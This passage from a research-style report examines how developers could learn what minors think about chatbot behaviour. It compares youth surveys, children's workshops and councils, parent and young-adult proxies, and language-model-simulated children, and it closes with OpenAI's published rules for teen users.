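|---|---|---|---|
| PISA, the OECD's school assessment | 15-year-olds in school | 81 countries and economies in 2022 | School, learning, well-being; in 2018 also migration and other cultures |
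| International Civic and Citizenship Education Study (ICCS) | Eighth grade, usually about 14 | 22 countries and two German states in 2022 | Democracy, trust in institutions, equal rights, the environment |
| Health Behaviour in School-aged Children (HBSC) | 11, 13 and 15 | 44 countries and regions in 2021–22, mostly European | Life satisfaction, family, friends, school; more on health and behaviour than opinion |
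| Monitoring the Future | Grades 8, 10 and 12, about 13 to 18 | United States | Drugs and their risks; wider social attitudes, mainly in grade 12 |
| UNICEF's Changing Childhood, with Gallup | 15–24, and 40 and over | 21 countries in 2021 | Childhood, trust, technology, climate, the future |
| Pew's teen survey | 13–17 | United States | AI's effects and abilities |

ICCS is the best substitute for OpinionQA at this age, because its questions cover public affairs and have fixed answer options. A developer could test a model against it in the same way, country by country. In many of the questions, pupils say whether they agree with a statement, so some of the recorded agreement may just come from a habit of saying yes.

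The UNICEF survey is the only one in the table designed to ask young people and much older adults the same questions in many countries. But its younger group is mostly adults. If a country had 500 respondents spread evenly from 15 to 24, only about 150 would be under 18, and results for them would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Older surveys are useful mainly for their wording. *Item Nonresponse in Face to Face Interviews with Children* mentions one such survey, Britain's Young People's Social Attitudes Survey, which last questioned 12- to 19-year-olds in 2003.

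Pew's is the only one of these surveys that focuses on AI, and its questions are more about what teenagers expect of AI than about how a chatbot should answer them. None of the surveys offers a broad set of opinions from children under 11. PISA, ICCS, HBSC and Monitoring the Future sample through schools, so they miss teenagers who have left school, a large share of the age group in some poorer countries. Monitoring the Future's grade 12 sample also includes many 18-year-olds, whom anyone building an opinion target would have to separate from the minors.

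A target for chatbot behaviour will therefore need new questions, but it is still worth repeating a few from PISA or ICCS word for word in the new survey. If 15-year-olds in the new sample answer the PISA questions very differently from those in PISA, the builder will know that the sample may be unusual before using any of its answers about AI.

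## Consulting minors in workshops, panels and assemblies

People who take a survey can only answer the questions in it. In a workshop, a 14-year-old can explain why she holds a view, propose something the adults left off the list, or object to the question itself. But a workshop can't show how many other 14-year-olds agree with her, so it can't produce the distribution of answers that an opinion target needs. Workshops can still supply principles for a model to follow and a range of views to include in a survey.

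Workshops bring a group together once or a few times. Panels, often called youth councils, keep the same members for months or years. Assemblies usually choose members by lottery, brief them on the evidence and ask them to agree on recommendations. Ireland held a children's assembly on biodiversity in 2022, with 35 members aged 7 to 17. A lottery reduces the bias towards keen volunteers, but a group of 35 would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points on an evenly split question.

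### What a group can add

*AI Is Changing Teens' Lives* (Fischer, Harrison and Figueroa, 2026) draws on interviews and discussions with dozens of teenagers and AI developers. Most of the teenagers thought that banning chatbots for minors wouldn't work on its own. Fischer and colleagues explain that many minors would get round the age checks and could end up using worse-designed tools. Many of the teenagers also dismissed a New York rule that makes AI companion services tell users they are talking to AI, because such notices are easy to ignore. They wanted the service to nudge them towards other people or offline activities. A survey asking only whether teenagers support the notice would have missed this alternative.

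The article is an opinion piece by a high-school student and two academics, so its "most" and "many" are not estimates for all US teenagers. The idea of nudges is still useful because a developer can test it no matter how many teenagers suggested it.

Participants can also reject the premise of a question, which a rating scale would not let them do. In *Representation Bias of Adolescents in AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues asked teenagers to write instructions for describing teenagers fairly. One replied that teenagers differ too much for any single way of representing them all to be accurate.

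A small group is much better at revealing a view than at measuring it. If a share p of minors hold a view and a developer picks n minors at random, the chance that at least one participant holds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of minors hold a view, a random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 87 has a 99% chance. But a sample of 30 would give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on an evenly split question. Workshop participants are rarely a random sample, and a child with an unpopular opinion may keep quiet in front of classmates, so the real chance of hearing the view is often lower.

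For Overton pluralism, where the model lays out the reasonable answers, a developer mainly needs a range of views. For distributional pluralism, a workshop is most useful before the survey, when it can supply answer options. A question about long chatbot sessions could offer "remind me that it's AI", "suggest I talk to someone I know" and "don't interrupt me", and a representative sample of teenagers could then choose among them.

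### Lundy's conditions and Hart's ladder

In 2007, Laura Lundy, a children's-rights scholar at Queen's University Belfast, argued that letting children speak satisfies only part of their right to be heard. She set out four conditions, which a developer can use to check its own consultation.

| Condition | What it requires | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Space | A safe and inclusive opportunity to form and express a view | How it recruited participants, and which children it couldn't reach |
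| Voice | Help with expressing the view | The materials, the languages, and the alternatives to speaking in front of a group |
| Audience | Someone who listens to the view | Who received the results, and whether they can change the model |
| Influence | Action on the view, where appropriate | Which decisions changed, which didn't, and why |

Workshop facilitators can provide space and voice, but even an excellent outside facilitator can't guarantee audience and influence, because those depend on the developer.

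Roger Hart's ladder of participation, which UNICEF published in 1992, is useful for spotting tokenism. The lowest three of its eight rungs are manipulation, decoration and tokenism. In tokenism, children appear to have a voice but have little choice about the subject or how to discuss it, and little time to form an opinion. On the fifth rung, adults design and run the project, but children understand it and the adults take their opinions seriously. On the higher rungs, children share decisions or start projects themselves.

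Hart didn't mean that every project should reach the top of the ladder. For a model that a company controls, a reasonable minimum is the fifth rung, which requires the developer to tell participants what it will do with their views.

### The workshops behind General comment No. 25

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child held an international consultation for its 2021 comment on digital technology. In *Our Rights in the Digital World*, Third and Moody (2021) describe how their team at Western Sydney University designed the consultation and analysed the results.

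Adults chose the themes. The team compared two earlier consultations with a draft outline of the comment to find topics on which children across cultures had not yet given their views. The themes included privacy, new technologies and trust in adult institutions. The team divided the participating countries into two groups and gave each about half of the themes. All participants were to do an opening activity on children's rights. Local organisers then picked two to four more modules that they thought would interest their group.

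Universities, charities and UNICEF offices recruited 709 participants. They focused particularly on children who are often left out, including disabled children, refugees, children living on the street and children in trouble with the law. Participants were aged 9 to 22, so some were adults. The number per country ranged from 6 in New Zealand to 60 in Brazil.

The 69 workshops took place between May and September 2019, in 19 languages. They were designed to include three to five hours of face-to-face activities. Participants drew, wrote stories, made collages, answered short questions, worked through scenarios and talked in groups. They filled in standard worksheets, which made it easier to compare answers between countries.

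Local organisers translated the answers into English where necessary. At the university, one researcher gave each response a code and grouped the codes into themes, and a second checked the result. Organisers in ten countries also analysed their own participants' answers, which helped the team interpret comments that depended on local context.

The findings informed the first draft of the comment, and the Committee used six quotations in the introduction to the final text. In three of them, children describe what digital technology does for them, such as helping them find information or cheering them up. In the others, children ask for help with untrustworthy information and express concern about data. One was "worried about my data being shared". The Committee cites a summary of the consultation as the source but doesn't give the speakers' ages or countries.

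Quotations in an introduction don't show that children changed any of the recommendations. Participants asked for less surveillance by companies and parents, and paragraph 21 of the comment asks states to make parents aware of children's need for privacy. The workshops may have influenced that paragraph, but the experts who drafted the comment might have written it anyway. A list of changes between drafts, with a reason for each, would be better evidence.

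Third and Moody warn that the data are not statistically representative. Participants did different activities, so each percentage in the report covers only those who did the relevant activity. The team also couldn't check the translations, and some facilitators had more experience than others. The answers from these 709 participants therefore can't provide the shares for an opinion target.

The Committee counts 28 countries, while Third and Moody count 27, which matches the list in their table. The number of children also varies. *Explanatory Notes*, by 5Rights Foundation, the charity that advised the Committee on the drafting, gives a total of over 1,000 children consulted during drafting and 709 for the workshops. The charity links the larger group to a children's version of the comment, so the other 300 or so may have worked on that version.

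Child Rights Connect's *Adopted General Comment No. 25* describes a separate submission on the draft, informed by more than 35 children aged 13 to 18 in 15 countries. It is unclear whether the figure of over 1,000 includes them. The correct figure to cite for the workshop findings is 709.

### Scottish schoolchildren on AI

Children's Parliament, a Scottish children's-rights charity, ran a project on AI from 2022 to 2025 with the Scottish AI Alliance and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The charity's *Exploring Children's Rights and AI* (2023) describes the first stage, which involved 87 children aged 7 to 11 at four schools.

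Only 11 of the 78 children who answered an opening survey were confident that they knew what AI is and does. One 10-year-old wondered whether the school bell was AI. The organisers therefore taught the subject before asking for views. Children wrote rules for an imaginary AI cat flap and designed a system to predict which playground equipment a school would need. Some wanted the system to consider disabled children, so that its predictions would be fair.

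This teaching made the children's views better informed but less typical. After months of activities, they probably knew more about AI than most children their age, and adults had chosen the examples they learned from. This trade-off is acceptable for a developer that wants principles, but it would be a serious flaw in a survey.

In the second stage, each class explored one theme and spent a day with an organisation working on AI, such as a health-service team developing diagnostic tools. A smaller group of children, called Investigators, then turned the classes' views into 12 calls to action. One was that companies should ask children before using their data to train AI. Another was that AI should support teachers rather than replace them, because teachers understand children's feelings.

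The reason makes that second call much more useful to a developer. On its own, "support, not replace" could mean that a chatbot shouldn't explain fractions, since that is a teacher's job. The children's concern about feelings suggests instead that the chatbot can explain fractions, but should encourage a pupil who mentions being bullied to talk to a teacher or another trusted adult. This rule is still an adult's interpretation, so the developer should show it to the children, with a few sample replies, before using it.

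The charity's final report, Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and A.I* (2026), puts the total at 140 children, 25 of them Investigators, and describes several results:

- A working group that included the charity made children's rights a founding principle of an AI curriculum framework for Scottish schools.
- Scottish Government officials drafted guidance for teachers with wording close to the call about supporting teachers.
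- A research team in Glasgow started planning a group of children and parents to advise on its hospital studies.

None of these is a change to a commercial chatbot, and the evidence comes from the charity and its partners. Judy Robertson, a professor who worked on the curriculum framework, particularly credits a member of the charity's staff who campaigned to make children's rights prominent in it. In that case the children's views had influence partly because an adult kept arguing for them in meetings the children didn't attend. A developer could give an employee the same job.

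Children's Parliament acknowledges that all the workshops took place in mainstream schools, so children in special schools, children taught at home and those who rarely attend school did not take part. The charity had also wanted to create a permanent way for children to influence AI policy, but it spent the last stage of the project on teaching materials instead and concludes that lasting mechanisms "eluded us".

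### Teenagers in the United States and Nepal

Wolfe and colleagues worked with 13 teenagers in the United States and 18 in Nepal, all aged 13 to 17. They call the sessions workshops, but almost everyone took part alone, either in a video call or in their own time after watching a recording. The study therefore shows individual teenagers' views rather than what they might have concluded after a discussion.

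The participants listed words they associated with teenagers, rated 20 character traits and completed sentences such as "At school, the teenager…". The researchers gave the same sentence openings to language models. About 30% of the completions from two English-language models, GPT2-XL and LLaMA-2-7B, described social problems such as violence or drug use, compared with fewer than 4% of the US teenagers' completions. In Nepali, the figures were 13% for the model and under 1% for the teenagers.

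These models are old and, unlike chatbots, only continued a piece of text, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The comparison may also exaggerate the gap, because the researchers had asked for help teaching AI about teenagers, so participants had a reason to present their age group well.

The teenagers' instructions to AI are more useful today. Nine of the 13 US participants wanted AI to show how diverse teenagers are, while ten of the 18 Nepalese participants listed positive traits for it to mention. A developer that summarised both as "teenagers want fairer descriptions" would miss this difference. It also couldn't conclude that about 70% of US teenagers want an emphasis on diversity. Even if the 13 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 42% to 87%.

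One US participant suggested that AI could search past chats with teenagers to learn about their shared interests. Unless the teenagers in those chats had agreed, this would conflict with the Scottish children's call for companies to ask before using their data. A survey could measure how many minors hold each view. Wolfe and colleagues don't report that their findings changed any model.

### Youth councils and expert councils

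Stocktonia's *California recruits teens to help advise on state's AI and technology decisions* (2026) reports that California is setting up a teen technology council, the second in a US state after New York's in 2025. The council's topics include AI in classrooms, safety and deepfake images. The state plans to recruit members at events in autumn 2026 and train them in spring 2027, so the council has not yet had a chance to influence policy.

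Consulting experts on young people is different from consulting minors themselves. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* includes researchers who study technology and youth development, and the company remains responsible for its own decisions. These experts can advise on how to treat minors as users, but their advice is not evidence of what minors think.

OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* lists teens among the groups the company says it works closely with, along with parents, educators and child-safety experts. To judge that work by Lundy's conditions, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI chose the teenagers, what it asked them and what it changed afterwards.

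### How consultations go wrong

Volunteers tend to be confident and already interested. Wolfe and colleagues recruited their US participants through parents who had agreed to hear about research, and California's plan to recruit at events may favour teenagers who already attend them. Children's Parliament chose its first Investigators partly for their enthusiasm, although it also looked for children who might benefit educationally or socially. It also worked with whole classes, which was a better safeguard because a class includes quiet and bored children too. Written or anonymous answers can help those children contribute.

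Adults can also change what children said when summarising it. For example, a comment made in Arabic in the General comment No. 25 consultation passed through a translator and at least two researchers before it could reach the drafters. The translator and researchers each had to decide what the child meant or what mattered most. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the original words, recording minority views and asking participants to correct the summary before anyone acts on it.

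Participants may never learn what came of their input, or may learn it too late to care. A child who was 11 when the Scottish project began would have been 14 or 15 when the final report came out. A developer should report back within months, even if only to say that it hasn't decided yet. A school or youth group is often the best channel, since the developer may have deleted participants' contact details to protect their privacy.

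Consultation can also come after the decision. Once a company has trained a model, teenagers' views on its tone can still affect the instructions it receives in use or a later round of tuning, but their views on whether to train it on children's chats come too late for that model. Fischer and colleagues want young people involved from agenda-setting through to evaluation. If that isn't possible, the invitation should state which decisions are still open, even if only the tone of the replies can change.

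## Using parents, young adults or simulated children as stand-ins

A developer that can't question minors directly may use proxies to answer in their place. Parents know their own child and can consent for themselves, young adults are close to teenagers in age, and a language model can play a child without anyone's consent. The proxies' answers can be useful, but only if the developer knows exactly what it asked them.

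### Three questions for a parent

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot should offer emotional support to 14-year-olds. The developer could ask a father what his daughter thinks, what would be good for her, or what he wants as her parent. He could reasonably answer each question differently. He might expect her to like the idea and believe a little support would do her no harm, but not want it himself because he would rather she came to him.

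| Question for the parent | What the answers measure | What could prove an answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What does your child think? | Parents' estimate of minors' opinions | The child's own answer |
| What would be good for your child? | Parents' judgement of minors' welfare | Evidence about the child's welfare |
| What do you want for your child? | Parents' own preferences | Nothing the child says |

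When the reference population is minors, parents' answers can estimate the opinion target only if the question asks what the child thinks. Parents' own wishes are also a legitimate opinion target, but their reference population is parents. Parents' legal role in guiding a child is a good reason to collect those wishes, but it doesn't justify labeling them as teenagers' opinions.

*Informal carers' perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies* describes two kinds of proxy report in health research. In a "proxy-person" report, the proxy answers as the patient would. In a "proxy-proxy" report, the proxy gives their own view of the patient. US and European medicines regulators generally use "proxy" to mean the proxy-person kind.

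The instructions given to stand-ins affect how closely their answers match those of the people they represent. *Self-reported quality of life in progressive cognitive decline* cites a meta-analysis of dementia research that compared carers' ratings with patients' own. The gap was 0.53 standard deviations when carers gave their own view and 0.25 when they tried to answer as the patient would. Carers of adults with dementia are in a different position from parents of teenagers, so the exact figures may not apply to parents.

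If a survey doesn't specify whose view it wants, some parents will answer for the child and others for themselves. It is safer to ask for both views, one after the other. *Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)* found that proxies in adult social care understood the two questions and liked being able to keep their own opinion separate.

### What Pew's parents knew

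Pew's 2025 survey included both teenagers and their parents, which gives a rare chance to check parents' answers against those of their own teenagers. McClain and colleagues report that 51% of parents said that, as far as they knew, their teen used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. Another 18% of parents said their teen did not use chatbots, 28% weren't sure and 4% had never heard of chatbots.

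Whether parents appear to underestimate teenagers' use depends on how one treats the parents who weren't sure. Among parents who answered yes or no, 74% said yes (51 out of 69), so a researcher who dropped the rest would overestimate teenagers' use by 10 points instead of underestimating it by 13. Many parents didn't know whether their teen used chatbots, and 42% said they never talked with their teen about using them.

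These totals don't show how many parents were right. With 51% of parents and 64% of teenagers saying yes, the share of parent-teenager pairs in which both said yes could be anywhere from 15% to 51%. Narrowing that range requires comparing each parent's answer with their own teenager's.

An older finding also suggests that many parents don't know about their children's AI use, but it is weaker evidence. *LLMs and Childhood Safety* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a literature review, cites a finding that 58% of students aged 12 to 18 used ChatGPT for school and only 30% of parents knew. Elsewhere, the review gives the 58% figure as "half".

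Pew also asked parents whether they would be OK with their teen getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot. Of all parents, 18% said yes, 58% said no and 20% weren't sure. Among teenagers, 12% had sought such support. The 18% measures parents' approval and the 12% measures teenagers' use, so the two figures can't show whether parents and teenagers agree. A parent who disapproves isn't mistaken if their teen has done it anyway, and a teenager who has never wanted such support may still think that chatbots should offer it to others. Of these two comparisons, only the one about whether the teen uses chatbots tests parents' accuracy.

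Parents disagree with one another too. In households with incomes below $30,000, 30% of parents were OK with emotional support from a chatbot, compared with 16% in middle-income households and 18% in those earning $75,000 or more. Anyone who builds a target from parents' wishes has to weight the parents as carefully as they would weight teenagers.

### What parents can see and what they can't

Researchers have compared parents' answers with children's most thoroughly on health-related quality of life, which covers how well a child functions and feels. The table gives results from *Exploring Health‐Related Quality of Life in Children With Pulmonary Hypertension*, *Health-related quality of life in children with HIV/AIDS*, *Early intervention influences positively quality of life* (a trial involving children born prematurely), *Assessing health-related quality of life in Chinese children and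 adolescents with cancer* and *Sex differences in children's health status*, which used Dutch schools. Most report the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when parents and children give identical scores and near 0 when a parent's score does not help predict the child's. The pulmonary hypertension study reports an ordinary correlation (r).

| Children | Statistic | Physical | Emotional | Social | School |
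|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With pulmonary hypertension | r | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| With HIV, in Kathmandu | ICC | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| In the premature-birth trial, age 9 | ICC | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| With cancer, in China | ICC | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68–0.72 | – |
| In Dutch schools, ages 8–12 | ICC | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

In four of the five groups, parents and children agreed more about physical functioning than about feelings. A parent can watch a child climb the stairs but has to infer how sad the child is. The very low agreement about school in two of the studies fits this explanation, since parents don't see their children there.

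The Dutch pupils are an exception. Agreement at ages 8 to 12 was highest on emotions, and the lowest agreement in the study was on physical functioning at ages 13 to 17 (0.34). *Is there a difference between child self-ratings and parent proxy-ratings*, a review of research on attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, also found mixed results. Four of the 11 studies that reported separate areas of life found better agreement on physical health, and one found the reverse. Lower agreement on children's inner states is common enough to make a builder wary of asking parents about them, but the builder can't use it to predict how accurate parents will be on a particular question.

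Parents' scores can also correlate strongly with children's but differ in level. If every parent gave a score 10 points below their child's, r would be 1, but the parents' average would be 10 points too low. In the pulmonary hypertension study, children rated their physical and emotional quality of life significantly higher than their parents did, despite the strong correlations. An opinion target consists of levels, so a difference in level matters more than the correlation.

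The direction of parents' error depends on the family, so a builder cannot correct their answers by subtracting a standard amount of pessimism. *Health-Related Quality of Life in Children with Acute Leukaemia* reports that parents consistently see more impairment than children do, especially in emotional matters. But *Children of Parents with a Mental Illness* reports that parents of healthy children tend to overstate quality of life compared with parents of ill children. Most families in a general opinion survey have healthy children.

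### Guessing a teenager's values

In *Congruence Gaps Between Adolescents With Cancer and Their Families*, Friebert, Grossoehme and colleagues (2020) asked about values, which are closer to opinions than quality of life is. They surveyed 80 pairs, each made up of a cancer patient aged 14 to 20 and a family member, nearly always a parent. They interviewed each person alone. Patients were asked, for example, "How comfortable are you talking about death?", and relatives were asked how comfortable they thought the patient was.

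To measure agreement on each question, the researchers sorted the answers into two groups, such as "important" and everything else, and calculated

PABAK = 2p − 1

where p is the share of pairs that agree. (The letters stand for prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa.) The score is 1 if every pair agrees and 0 if half of them do.

The score was 0.95 on the importance of honest answers from doctors, but this does not necessarily show deep understanding. All 80 patients rated honesty as important, so a stranger who guessed "important" every time would have scored 1.

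Patients were divided on whether it was important to be off life support when dying. Of the 80, 48 said it was. Relatives guessed correctly in 40 pairs, which gives a score of 0. The stranger would have been right 48 times and scored 0.20. The published counts also allow a closer look:

| Relative's guess about life support | Pairs | Patients who rated it important |
|---|---|---|
| Important | 40 | 24 (60%) |
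| Anything else | 40 | 24 (60%) |

Patients were equally likely to think it important whatever their relatives guessed, so the guesses gave no information about the patients' views. Tossing a coin 80 times would have produced much the same result. But the totals, 50% for relatives and 60% for patients, are only 10 points apart, so a developer who compared only the totals might accept these relatives as reasonable proxies.

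Relatives were much better at guessing whether patients would consider comfort from clergy or religious services important. It was important to 80% of patients whose relatives guessed it would be (47 of 59), compared with 24% of those whose relatives guessed otherwise (5 of 21). Families usually know whether a teenager is religious, but many have never discussed life support. How well parents know their children's opinions on chatbots probably falls somewhere in between, depending on how much the family talks about them. Because the sample was small and the subject extreme, these percentages are more useful as a reason for caution about using stand-ins than as an estimate of how accurate parents would be on AI.

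### Adults valuing health for an imagined child

Health economics has gone further than any other field in letting adults answer for children. To judge whether a treatment is worth its price, health agencies need a value for each state of health, on a scale where 0 is dead and 1 is full health. The EQ-5D-Y is a questionnaire in which children, typically aged 8 to 15, describe their own health. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood, each at three levels of severity, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible states. Adults assign the values to these states.

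Devlin, Pan and colleagues (2022) summarise the international protocol in *Valuing EQ-5D-Y*. About 1,000 adults from the general public each make 15 online choices between two health states, with a 10-year-old child in mind. These choices show which problems matter most but don't place them on the scale from 0 to 1, so another 200 adults do time trade-off tasks in interviews. If an adult considers 10 years in a health state as good as 7 years in full health, that state has a value of 0.7.

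It is not entirely clear which question these adults are answering. The protocol's instruction, as quoted in *Nothing about us, without us?* (Hoogenboom, Reckers-Droog and colleagues, 2025), begins "Considering your views about a 10-year-old child" and asks which state the adult prefers, so the answer is the adult's own preference. *Child- versus adult-perspective composite time trade-off valuations for the EQ-5D-Y-3L* describes the task as saying which state would be better for the child, which is a judgement about welfare. According to Devlin and colleagues, a Dutch team also asked an additional sample of 203 adults what a 10-year-old would prefer. All three questions for a parent therefore appear in the literature on a single questionnaire.

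For *Comparison of Adult and Adolescent Preferences Toward EQ-5D-Y-3L Health States* (2021), Prevolnik Rupel, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues gave the online choices to at least 700 adolescents aged 11 to 17 and 1,000 adults in each of Germany, Slovenia and Spain. The two groups' preferences differed significantly in all three countries, but their priorities were broadly similar. In Slovenia and Spain, adolescents gave more weight to mobility and self-care and less to pain than adults did.

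Of the adolescents who finished, 89% met the study's quality standard, compared with 79% of adults, though Spanish adolescents made more logical errors than Spanish adults. For simple choices between two options, this is good evidence against assuming that adult proxies give cleaner data than 11- to 17-year-olds.

The comparison is weaker evidence on how accurate adults are as proxies, because the adolescents answered for themselves while the adults answered for a 10-year-old. A 16-year-old and an adult could disagree because of their own ages, because of the age of the child the adult had in mind, or because people choose differently for others. Lipman, Reckers-Droog and colleagues (2021) make a related point in *Self vs. other, child vs. adult* about comparisons with adult health values, where the protocol changes both the patient's age and whose health is at stake. A direct test would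 ask adults to predict what a particular adolescent will choose, and then ask that adolescent.

The protocol's authors had reasons for asking only adults. Hoogenboom and colleagues list three of them and reply to each.

Hoogenboom and colleagues argue that being too young to vote need not exclude people under 18 from decisions on public health, because the voting age is itself in dispute and a democratic society can give people a say in other ways.

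Some of the tasks require respondents to weigh years of life against death. Children may misunderstand these tasks, and it may be wrong to ask children to do them. The title of a study of adolescents' and adults' perceptions of the tasks, *'Like holding the axe on who should live or not'*, suggests that the worry is real. But the online choices don't mention death, and Devlin and colleagues report a debate over whether adolescents should do those alone.

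Another argument for asking adults, which *Valuing child and adolescent health* calls the "payer perspective", is that they pay for health care through taxes. Hoogenboom and colleagues reply that taxpayers may want their money spent on what children themselves value, and that children already pay sales taxes and will pay other taxes later.

These arguments carry less weight for an opinion target. Few questions about a chatbot's behaviour involve trading away years of life, so the strongest reason for not asking children rarely applies. Parents who pay for a subscription have a fair claim to be asked what they want from it, but paying doesn't make them better judges of what a teenager thinks. The voting argument has some force for questions about public policy, but very little for whether an explanation of fractions is clear.

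Another possible defence of adult values is that adults may rightly overrule a child's short-sighted preferences. Hoogenboom and colleagues accept that this could justify some of the difference between adults' and children's values, but there is no agreed standard for telling justified differences from mistakes. Even if the defence holds, it supports using adults to judge children's welfare but does not show that they can supply children's opinions.

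### Young adults

Most survey panels already include people aged 18 to 29, so a builder could use their answers in place of teenagers' answers or extend a trend among adults to younger ages. Pew's figures on chatbot use, given earlier, allow a rough test. Use was 61% at ages 30 to 49 and 66% at ages 18 to 29, a rise of about 0.3 percentage points for each year younger, measured between the midpoints of the two age bands.

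| Age | Use predicted from adults | Use reported by teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| 15–17 | 68% | 68% |
| 13–14 | 69% | 57% |

The prediction is exactly right for the older teenagers and 12 points too high for the younger ones. The adult data show no sign of this drop. Use is also easier to extrapolate than opinion, because opinions can depend on a person's legal position. A 19-year-old no longer needs to worry that a parental control will let her mother read her messages, and she may see such controls differently for that reason alone.

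Asking young adults to remember being 15 doesn't solve this, because most people aged 18–29 never used ChatGPT as minors. It came out in November 2022, so anyone aged 22 or over in late 2026 was already an adult.

Friebert and colleagues directly compared patients aged 14 to 17 with young adults aged 18 or over. In the younger group, 12% were very comfortable talking about death and 55% had heard of hospice, compared with 32% and 87% in the older group. Each group had about 40 patients and the analysis was exploratory, but the differences are large for people only a few years apart. Young adults can help test a questionnaire before it goes to minors, but their answers should still be labelled "18–29".

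### Simulated children

In *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages*, Murali, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) used a language model to play children in four age groups, from 6–8 to 15–17. They told the model what age to play and how to type, restricted its vocabulary, limited the length of its messages, and made its wording more random for the younger ages. The simulated children then had short conversations with four chatbots, including GPT-5, and another model scored the chatbots' replies for safety. The average score was 0.797 with simulated 9- to 11-year-olds and 0.715 with 6- to 8-year-olds.

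The researchers compared the simulation's language with CHILDES, a database of real children's speech, and found no statistically significant differences in sentence length, variety of vocabulary or complexity of grammar. For the youngest group, average utterance length was 4.2 in the simulation and 4.1 in the database. Expert reviewers could also tell the simulated age groups apart fairly reliably.

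Neither check involved a child's opinion. A model can write sentences of the right length for a 7-year-old and have them express any view. Murali and colleagues claim only that the simulation is plausible, not that it reproduces real children. They offer it as a minimum safety test, which a chatbot could pass and still be unsafe. The design is sensible for that purpose because it keeps real children away from harmful replies.

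Using the same simulated children to fill an opinion target would be a mistake, partly because the researchers wrote some of the children's attitudes into the prompts. The prompt for every age group includes the sentence "You trust everything [the chatbot] says", so a survey of these agents on whether children trust AI would measure how closely the agents follow the prompt.

The randomness setting, called temperature, causes a subtler problem. If a model would choose option i with probability pᵢ at a temperature of 1, then at temperature τ the probability becomes

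pᵢ(τ) = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

Murali and colleagues set τ at 0.9 for ages 6 to 8 and 0.6 for ages 15 to 17. If the model's underlying probabilities for a yes-or-no question were 80% yes and 20% no at every age, the simulated younger children would say yes 82% of the time and the older ones 91%. That 9-point difference would come entirely from τ.

The published samples give another reason for caution. In one, a simulated 15- to 17-year-old is asked for help with fractions, as if it were the chatbot, and suggests discussing climate change or the ethics of AI instead. Some real teenagers might say that, but we can't tell from the sample how many would. In the US and Nepalese workshops, older models also portrayed teenagers much more negatively than the teenagers portrayed themselves.

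The best argument for simulation comes from research on adults. Murali and colleagues cite a Stanford project that reproduced individual people's responses with 85% accuracy, but note that such work has mostly neglected children. A similar result for minors would be useful, but obtaining it would require real minors' answers to the same questions. Until someone makes that comparison, simulated answers are only a model's guess about children, and training another model to match them would mean treating that guess as data.

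### When a proxy is acceptable, and how to check

When a child can't answer, a parent is the best available source. *EQ-5D-Y-3L and EQ-5D-Y-5L proxy report* notes that whether a child can answer depends on the child's development and comprehension and on the questionnaire, and that a report from someone who knows the child well is often the only feasible option. *Valuing health states for infants and toddlers* suggests that parents may be better placed than the general public to value these states, because they have current experience with a child of that age and few adults can remember being that young. But a 3-year-old has no opinion on how a chatbot should handle politics, so a parent's answer to that question gives only the parent's own opinion.

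When children can answer for themselves, parents are an acceptable additional source on things the parents regularly see, such as whether a child uses a tablet at breakfast. Parents are a poor source on secret use, private feelings and parental monitoring, because they either can't know the answer or have their own interest in it. In every case, researchers should ask parents what the child would say, allow "not sure" as an answer, and publish the results as "parents' estimates of their children's views".

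A builder who still wants to rely on parents should first test them on a paired sample:

1. Recruit about 400 parents, each with one child in the age range, and question the two separately. Use the planned survey questions, including some on which children are likely to disagree with each other.
2. Ask the child, "What do you think?" Ask the parent, "What do you think your child will answer?" and then, as a separate item, "What would you prefer?"
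3. Compare the two distributions. Decide beforehand how large a gap is tolerable, for example 10 percentage points.
4. Compare the answers pair by pair. Check whether parents predict their own child better than someone who always guesses the most common answer.
5. Repeat both comparisons for younger and older children, since a good result at 16 may hide a bad one at 11.

For a yes-or-no question, the margin of error on the gap between parents' and children's totals is approximately

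1.96 × √((d − δ²)/n)

where n is the number of pairs, d is the share of pairs that disagree and δ is the gap itself. With 400 pairs, 40% of them in disagreement, and a gap of 3 points, the margin is about 6 points. The true gap is then probably below 10 and the parents pass. With a gap of 6 points they would not. In the life-support example, with only 80 pairs, the 10-point gap has a margin of about 15 points, so that study could not have settled the matter either way.

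The check leaves out parents who refuse permission for their child to take part, and these parents may know less than the others about what their child thinks. It also can't cover children too young to answer, and results from the youngest children in the sample are at best a hint of what those younger children think.

Anyone who completes it will already have answers from 400 minors. If the sample is representative, those answers have a margin of error of about 5 points on an evenly split question, which is accurate enough for many purposes without parents' guesses.

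## Rules for under-18 users written by developers and experts

A developer can change how a model treats minors without collecting opinions from them or their proxies. In the usual approach today, some adults write rules for young users and others check whether the model follows the rules. This approach deals with minors as users, and the rule writers judge minors' welfare rather than estimate what minors think.

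### What the companies have published

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced principles for users aged 13 to 17 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). The company promises to put their safety first even when this conflicts with other goals, to encourage offline relationships, to treat teenagers without condescension but not as adults, and to set clear expectations. The model should take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, romantic or sexual roleplay, dangerous activities and body image, and with requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour.

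The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's principles for under-18 users. OpenAI also credits its expert council and a network of physicians with guiding its work on teen safety. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't mention any minors who commented on the principles, although it elsewhere lists teenagers among the groups it works with.

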